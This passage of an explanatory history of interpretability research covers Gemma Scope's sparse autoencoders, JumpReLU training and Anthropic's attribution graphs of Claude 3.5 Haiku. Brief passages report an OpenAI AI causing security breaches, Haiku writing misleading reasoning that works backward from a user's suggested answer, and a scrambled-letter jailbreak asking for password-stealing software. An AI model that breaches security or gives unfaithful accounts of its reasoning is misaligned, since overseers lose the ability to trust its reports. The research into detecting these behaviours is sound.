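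Two years later, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. During the talks, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 neuron explanations while at OpenAI.

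The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would independently evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's rules for these assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter a good deal because OpenAI has explored buying one of them.

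## Google DeepMind's choice of open Gemma models

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries on models whose weights they keep private, so outsiders could not check many of the results themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, built its main dictionaries for Gemma, a family of small open-weight models that Google publishes alongside its commercial Gemini models. The team released the first set, Gemma Scope, in July 2024 and a much larger one, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

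### Why not Gemini?

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the team's earlier work on Chinchilla, a private DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The project examined how the model, once it "knows" the answer to a multiple-choice question, finds the corresponding letter.

Google DeepMind chose Gemma mainly to help researchers outside the company. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that SAEs, unlike probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive and difficult to train. Existing SAEs for modern models mostly covered a single layer, and several of the models were private, so others couldn't easily build on the work. Shah and colleagues thought Gemma 2 was at a "sweet spot", small enough for academics to use fairly easily but large enough to behave in interesting ways.

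The team also prefers open models because other people can replicate the results, which is good scientific practice, and because the research is easier to publish. Work on Gemini can involve details that Google won't disclose, and one way to avoid disclosing them is to repeat the experiment on an open model.

Google also had a commercial interest. Google DeepMind wrote in its public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. On the same day, Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) presented new additions to the Gemma family in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a post for software developers. The release was good publicity for a product, though that doesn't make the scientific reasons less sound.

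Choosing Gemma meant that the team studied models much less capable than the ones Google's customers rely on. A dictionary fits the activations of one model, so researchers can't look up a deception feature from Gemma in Gemini. Methods and perhaps general findings may carry over, but someone with access to Gemini has to check. Google DeepMind later called coverage of models up to 27 billion parameters essential for studying behavior that emerges only at scale. By the same argument, researchers who have only Gemma will miss behavior that emerges only in larger models.

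In a recruitment post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that many of their team's research ideas gain little from being pursued inside a frontier lab, so it can be better for outsiders to pursue them. Other safety research needs frontier models, information about how they were made, and a lot of compute. This distinction is useful for dividing the work. Outsiders can use Gemma to investigate whether SAEs find meaningful features, but they can't find out whether Gemini has a hidden goal. In 2024, when the value of SAEs was still unproven, letting many people test them was probably worth more than a third private dictionary. When the team later applied interpretability in Gemini itself, it used probes.

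### JumpReLU: a threshold for every feature

The Gemma Scope dictionaries are JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had introduced earlier that month. Each feature $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns in training. The encoder first computes a score, $z_i = W_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot x + b_i$, and then

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

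Because a standard SAE has no separate threshold, its bias helps determine both whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and a bias that works well for one can work badly for the other.

The made-up dictionary from the first section shows how. The biases there were −4 for "bridge" and "California" and zero for "Golden Gate Bridge", which gave a perfect reconstruction of a question about the Golden Gate Bridge. Now suppose the model reads a statement about some other bridge, and its activation is (6, 0, 0). A JumpReLU SAE with no biases, and a threshold of 4.5 for each of these three features, does much better:

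| Feature | Score without bias | Standard SAE | JumpReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| California | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

The standard SAE underestimates "bridge" and wrongly activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature, giving a reconstruction of (4.16, 2.88, 0). Lowering that feature's bias to −4 would prevent the false activation, but would also cut the feature's strength on the original text from 5 to 1. The JumpReLU SAE reconstructs the new activation perfectly. It still reconstructs the old one perfectly as long as "question" has a lower threshold, such as 0.5.

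The training loss also changes:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The last term, called L0, is the number of active features. Each one adds λ to the loss regardless of its strength, so the penalty no longer causes shrinkage. It can still eliminate weak features. Dropping "question" from the original example adds 1 to the squared error and subtracts λ from the penalty, so it lowers the loss when λ is above 1.

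JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token, unlike OpenAI's TopK rule. It also compares each feature's score only with that feature's own threshold, so it doesn't have to sort the scores.

The difficulty is in learning the thresholds. Training normally works by calculating how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. A tiny change in a threshold usually does nothing at all, because no score in the batch lies exactly there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the *average* loss over all possible activations does change smoothly:

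$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (C_i - \lambda)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the average increase in squared error from switching the feature off when its score is at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such scores are. If $C_i$ is larger than the sparsity penalty for keeping the feature on, training lowers the threshold. Otherwise, training raises it. Training estimates the right-hand side from scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

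At the same sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations more accurately than the team's earlier gated SAEs, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. The improvement was in accuracy and convenience, as human raters and a language model found features from the three designs about equally interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of the features in a JumpReLU dictionary of 131,072 were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

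### Gemma Scope: breadth before size

The first release covered every layer of the two smaller models and three layers of the largest. In each layer of the smaller models, the team trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.

| Model | Layers covered | Places per layer | Features per dictionary in the main sets |
|---|---|---|---|
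| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 3 | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 3 | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | 1 | 131,072 |

The sets for the two smaller models add up to 408 dictionaries. The team also trained wider ones, with up to about a million features, for the residual stream at a few layers. It released most dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000.

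Together the main dictionaries have over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. That is roughly the size of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which covered one layer. DeepMind's team spread its features over about 200 places because it wanted to help researchers trace how a computation develops from layer to layer, and a bigger dictionary for one layer wouldn't help much with that.

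Lieberum and colleagues put the computing cost at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, while Google DeepMind put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. These sound like different claims but are nearly the same. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, 20% of GPT-3's training is about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Gemma 2 9B trained on eight trillion tokens, and 15% of its training comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. (The second figure leaves out the compute spent on a larger model that helped train Gemma.)

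An academic group would have trouble paying for this, but no single run was enormous. Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary with 131,072 features. At that rate, eight billion activations would take about a day.

Storage was the more unusual expense. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (about 22,500 TB) of activations, over 200 times the amount that Anthropic reportedly had to shuffle for its project. Eight billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TB at the full precision the team used. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model once to regenerate them.

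DeepMind shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, or roughly 240 batches, instead of doing the full shuffle that had caused Anthropic so much trouble. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that perfect shuffling wouldn't improve the results much, but they hadn't tested this systematically.

Reading the data back was harder. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required more than 1 GB per second from disk, and the team often trained several on the same layer at different sparsity levels. The team therefore set up shared servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to all the training jobs. Jobs that crashed or ran slowly could catch up later, but this meant that different SAEs might see the data in different orders.

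The team published test results for every SAE. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP part, which makes sense because everything later in the model depends on the stream. Of the types of text the team tried, the SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, possibly because their training text was mostly English. SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version, judged by their effect on its predictions, which helped anyone who couldn't afford to train a second set. Their reconstructions were somewhat worse on the chat version, though, by a measure of squared error.

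### Had anyone covered a whole model?

In January 2025, six months after Gemma Scope's release, Sharkey and colleagues wrote in a footnote that there had been "no public attempts" to apply dictionaries to every vector space in a model. They cited Gemma Scope as covering "various layers".

The remark was literally true, because Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the MLP's individual neurons, for the vectors that attention heads use to decide which tokens to copy from, or for the residual stream between the attention and MLP parts of a layer. But "various layers" understates the release's coverage. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two models, and a reader could easily conclude that nobody had yet done this for even one. Nanda and Arthur Conmy, another member of his team, co-wrote both papers, so the remark was probably meant literally.

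Covering a model with SAEs is also a modest achievement compared with explaining it. The main tests inserted one SAE at a time, so they didn't measure how well Gemma would work with reconstructions in every layer at once, when errors from early layers would affect later ones.

### A small team with a wide circle

The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors. Tom Lieberum led the evaluations and the work to speed up training, and designed the training code with Vikrant Varma. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed JumpReLU and led the training. János Kramár had written much of the underlying interpretability code. He also wrote Mishax, a tool for adapting that code to new Gemma models, which Nicolas Sonnerat helped make public. Conmy led the release of the weights and code, Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial, and Nanda coordinated the launch. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who run the larger safety groups that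 the team belongs to, advised the project.

The interpretability team is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted. Shah and colleagues reported that year that the larger team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They listed interpretability as one of its three big bets.

The team also supervises many researchers outside the company. Nanda has about 50 former students from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, according to the profile *Neel Nanda* on its website. The wider safety team advised more than 70 outside projects in the two years to July 2026, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Outside researchers generally can't examine Gemini's activations, so a team that supervises this many of them has its own reasons to want an open model with good research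 tools.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second release covered every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Each layer has SAEs in the same three places as before, with either 16,384 or 262,144 features and at two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, which makes more than 4,500 SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. The company believed the release was the largest of open interpretability tools by any AI lab.

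The chat versions matter because jailbreaks, refusals and misleading explanations happen in conversation. In 2024 the team made chat SAEs for only three layers of one model, using ordinary documents formatted as chats. For Gemma 3, the team had the models answer real user prompts from two public datasets. It then continued training the base SAEs on the resulting activations, which was faster than training new ones from scratch and makes the base and chat features easier to compare.

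In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also tried to capture features that a model spreads across several layers, the problem that Anthropic's Sonnet team had left unsolved. For every model, they trained crosscoders, which are dictionaries that work on four layers at once. Each crosscoder feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. They also released transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

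The computation a dictionary requires grows quickly with the number of layers it spans. If features in each layer can write to that layer and all later ones, a 26-layer model needs 351 sets of decoder weights, one for each pair of layers, and the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B would need 1,953. This is presumably why the team covered all the layers at once only in small models. To save computation, it adapted Leo Gao's GPU code from OpenAI. It also built the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones, skipping features in later layers that closely resembled ones it had already chosen.

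Two other changes addressed weaknesses of JumpReLU. The new sparsity penalty targets a chosen average number of active features, which gives researchers some of the convenience of TopK. A second penalty, on features that are active too often, eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 also addresses a flaw called feature absorption, in which a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one. In the made-up dictionary, the "bridge" feature is inactive on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, because training favors using fewer features and one specific feature can replace both "bridge" and "California". Anyone who relied on the "bridge" feature to find every text about bridges would miss the ones about the Golden Gate Bridge.

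Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, counteracts absorption by making smaller dictionaries inside the large one do the job by themselves. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\sum_{m}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features, and $m$ takes several values up to the full size of the dictionary. Suppose that one of the nested dictionaries contains only "bridge" and "California". To reconstruct the activation (3, 4, 1) as well as it can, it has to activate them at 3 and 4. Both features therefore become active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, as their names suggest they should. The full dictionary then needs three active features for this text instead of two, so it gives up some sparsity for features that are more dependable.

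The method has its own side effect, called hedging. A small dictionary with too few features for all the concepts in the text may blend concepts that often appear together. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a separate release of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, treats hedging as a problem for the inner dictionaries. It also reports that in toy models absorption and hedging push the encoder in opposite directions, so one can partly offset the other.

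### Releasing SAEs after turning away from them

By the second release, the team had moved most of its effort elsewhere, after mainly negative results from applying SAEs to practical tasks. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post, says the team had given basic research on such tools lower priority but hoped others would still find them useful.

McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE but were still interested in using them to trace circuits and debug strange behavior in models. They cited a surge of such work and the quality of the open research that the first release had made possible. They also asked outsiders to look for practical tasks on which SAEs could be compared with simpler methods, so the release may help settle whether the team was right to give SAEs less priority.

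The second collection also took fewer people. Its paper has six authors, and Callum McDougall led most of the project, reusing the training code, the shuffling method and much of the setup from 2024. The computers and storage were still expensive, and the team could have spent that money on something it believed in more. But it is reasonable for a lab to supply a tool that is no longer central to its own plans, because many organizations can use such a collection and only a few can afford to make one.

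There was also still no agreed measure of SAE quality in 2025, and the 2025 paper warns of this in almost the same words as the 2024 paper.

### What outsiders got and what they did with it

Anyone can download the dictionaries, run them on Gemma, steer the model with them or repeat the published tests. Neuronpedia hosts browsable versions, and its *Gemma Scope 2 Demo* focuses on safety-related features in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. This is far more access than OpenAI offered for GPT-4 or Anthropic for Sonnet. But the team did not release the training data or full training code for the first Gemma Scope, so outsiders can check what the dictionaries do more easily than they can reproduce them.

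Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secret knowledge in a model, and on training safer models. According to MATS, Conmy led a MATS project on how to extract such knowledge from models that researchers had trained as test cases. Such projects are only partly outside research, since a member of the team that built the tools supervised them.

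The tools also appear in papers on other subjects. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which argues that features are better than neurons for analyzing what a model knows, took its JumpReLU design from Lieberum and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces Gemma Scope 2 as background for asking what fine-tuning does to a model's internals, a question on both of the team's lists of open problems.

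## March 2025: attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The dictionaries of 2024 listed a model's features but didn't show how one led to another. Templeton and colleagues could show that a California feature helped Claude 3 Sonnet answer "Sacramento", but not what had activated that feature or which later features it had activated.

In July 2024, Chris Olah reviewed the open problems in interpretability in *The Next Five Hurdles*, a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important one, perhaps followed by the problem of turning many understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model. Researchers had since made so much progress on superposition that he thought they could work on the remaining obstacles in parallel and begin studying what models do with their features, which he called "neural network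 biology".

The lists were also far from complete. In another note published with it, Olah called the missing features "dark matter" and thought the rarest might be effectively impossible to find.

On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published two papers on the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for tracing these connections and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

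### Replacing the MLPs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are awkward for tracing connections because they decompose a model's state at one point, not the computation that leads to the next state. An MLP full of nonlinear neurons sits between SAE features in adjacent layers, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in place of neurons.

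Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a relative of the crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2. Each CLT feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the prediction for the MLP's output $y^{\ell}$ is

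$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is the same threshold function that Google DeepMind used in Gemma Scope. A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder direction for layer 3, layer 4 and so on to the end. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions, summed over the layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

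where the norm covers all of a feature's decoder directions together. The tanh function rises with small activations and levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs hardly more than a fairly strong one. This puts less pressure on strong activations than the penalty in the Sonnet SAEs, which kept growing.

The features span layers because models often amplify the same information repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, one path through the resulting diagram had seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features in the first layer, and the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

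The shorter paths through the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are easier to read, but they may misdescribe the model. The single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the CLT's graph leaves it out.

The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU, or roughly $11,500 at $3 an hour. A CLT has many more decoder weights than single-layer transcoders with the same number of features, about 20 times as many in a 40-layer model. The team still found CLTs at least as cost-effective, because they needed fewer features to reach the same quality.

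### How close the copy is

A CLT predicts the output of every MLP, so researchers can replace the model's MLPs with these predictions. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. They tested it on passages where the original model had predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%, which left out the easy cases. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time.

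This is a hard test because every layer's errors feed into the layers after it. Still, a copy that disagrees with the original half the time isn't a reliable guide to how the original works. The 50% figure applies only to the small research model, where the reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest Haiku dictionary. Haiku's replacement may well have been a worse match, although errors in two different models aren't strictly comparable.

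The team therefore didn't analyze the replacement model directly. For each prompt, it built a *local* replacement model by making two changes:

- It added an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
- It recorded Haiku's attention patterns on that prompt, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and kept them fixed. It did the same with the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream before each step.

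The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt because the error terms correct for whatever the CLT gets wrong. Even a CLT with useless features would match, so the match is no evidence that the features are any good.

### Why the connections become simple sums

With the attention patterns fixed, all that remains between one feature and another is addition and multiplication by constants. The residual stream is already a sum, each MLP output is now a sum of feature contributions and an error term, and each attention head copies a fixed fraction of a linear function of earlier tokens. The input to a feature $t$, before its threshold applies, is therefore a plain sum over everything that came before:

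$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Each term is one edge in the attribution graph, which is a diagram of what influenced what on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. For an edge from feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the formula is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

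Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $J_{\ell}$ describes how a change in the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the target, either directly along the stream or through the frozen attention heads. When both features are on the same token and no head is involved, the formula just measures how well the directions $s$ writes line up with the direction $t$ reads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 3 and three inputs:

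| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Error term | | | −0.4 |

The edges into "say Austin" add up to 3.8, which is above the threshold, so the feature is active at 3.8. Without the Texas feature, the sum would be 1.4 and "say Austin" would be off. The edges fully account for the feature's activity in the local model, although a researcher can't interpret the part that comes from the error term.

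The software calculates the edges by working backward from each target, using the same procedure that training uses to find how each weight affects the loss. It needs one backward pass per active feature. Outside researchers, Dunefsky and colleagues, had already built such graphs from single-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their own core logic as essentially the same. They mainly added cross-layer features, error nodes, a better way of pruning and an interface for exploring the graphs.

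### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the software takes the absolute size of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the table of these shares, then $A^2$ covers influence by way of one intermediate node, $A^3$ by way of two, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

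By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one edge in 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers then group similar nodes by hand into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "NDAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that mattered was that the word starts with D, so the team treated the three as one. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before running any experiments on them, which limits how much they could adjust their interpretation to fit the results. But the small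 diagrams in the papers, with perhaps a dozen boxes, still depend heavily on the researchers' judgment.

### Checking the graph against the real model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. To test it, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself and observed how later features and the answer changed.

Some of these checks are almost certain to succeed. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C making a certain word more likely. Turning A down will almost always turn B down, because the experiment uses the same weights that produced the edge between them. The effects on C and on the word are the informative results.

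Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, which is fairly good. They also disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models still pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but over several layers they diverged considerably. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this second test than smaller ones.

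The researchers usually tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They suspected this was necessary because their features captured only part of each mechanism. A successful test is therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

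### From Dallas to Austin

The introductory example in Lindsey and colleagues' paper is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first think of Texas and then of its capital, but a language model could have memorized the answer from similar sentences.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

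Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Turning down the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The path from Dallas to Texas and the path for naming a capital are therefore fairly independent, as expected from the graph.

The team then tried replacing Texas with California inside the model. It made a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When it turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that weren't U.S. states sometimes needed larger changes to the features.

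The swap is better evidence than the Kobe Bryant example from Sonnet because it shows that the later part of the mechanism takes a place and returns its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the Texas step and how much through the shortcut.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Haiku produces one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

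The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before Haiku had written any of the line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, apparently by favoring a comparison that could end with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in turn. It affected the last word only when they inserted it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

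The random sample makes this one of the better-supported findings in the paper, and it contradicted the team's expectations. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always choose the rhyme in advance, or the CLT lacked features for many of the words it chose.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. According to the graph, it uses two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

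The second route depends on "lookup table" features, each of which responds to a particular combination, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If a feature exceeds its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also do so for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers.

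When the researchers suppressed the feature for a final 6, the last-digit route stopped working but the rough route kept working, and Haiku answered 98. It looks as if Haiku had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. Someone who looked only at the feature's strongest examples might never have realized that predicting the year involved addition.

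Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had reached 95. Its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also made a graph for this conversation and found the same two routes leading to 95. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to do addition through whatever weights training produced.

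In another case, Haiku's written reasoning was misleading in a more worrying way. The problem involved multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly, and the user said they had worked out a final answer of 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by working backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new one. On a similar problem with a square root that Haiku could calculate, the hint didn't change the final answer. The team chose these cases with a good idea of what it would find, so the cases don't show that the method can catch misleading reasoning that nobody suspects.

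### When a name looks familiar

Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku guesses pickleball. When it is acting as an assistant and is asked which sport Batkin plays, it responds that it can't find an athlete by that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default in the assistant role. For a name like Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball".

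To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned these features down for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

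The same features helped to explain a mistake that nobody had engineered. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognized the name, and they suppressed the features that would have made it say it didn't know. When the team turned down the "known answer" features far enough, Haiku declined to answer. Recognizing a person without knowing their papers is a plausible cause of some hallucinations, but the evidence is one question about one researcher.

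### The other three quarters

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found this share hard to quantify, and it depends on their own judgment of what was satisfying. The published cases are all successes, and even there the researchers believed they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They reasonably described the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but the cases can't show how common those mechanisms are.

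Error terms cause some of the failures. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in a sentence with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This gap is unfortunate because someone investigating an attack would want to examine unusual inputs like this one.

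Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised a related objection to SAEs. Inserting even one SAE can make a model perform like one trained with less than half the compute, as OpenAI had found with GPT-4, and studying circuits requires inserting several at once. The error terms restore the model's output, but they don't resolve the objection, because they move whatever the dictionary missed into nodes that nobody can read.

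A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* called the addition study a true insight but worried about the error terms and simplifying assumptions. The commenter considered the work mainly an engineering success with few new concepts, and hoped that more compute and research would shrink the errors. Larger dictionaries did shrink them in Anthropic's tests, with diminishing returns.

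Larger dictionaries also made other problems worse. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialized as the dictionary grew.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. To explain why Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. They learned this by comparing the prompt about Jordan with the one about Batkin. Without a second prompt for comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

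To avoid such problems, Ameisen and colleagues also tried mapping the connections once for all prompts, which is possible because the CLT's weights don't depend on the text. They found many strong connections that made no sense, because so many features share the residual stream that some line up by accident. Many of the strongest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens. The approach worked much better when the team looked only at features active on two-digit addition problems.

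### What attention hides

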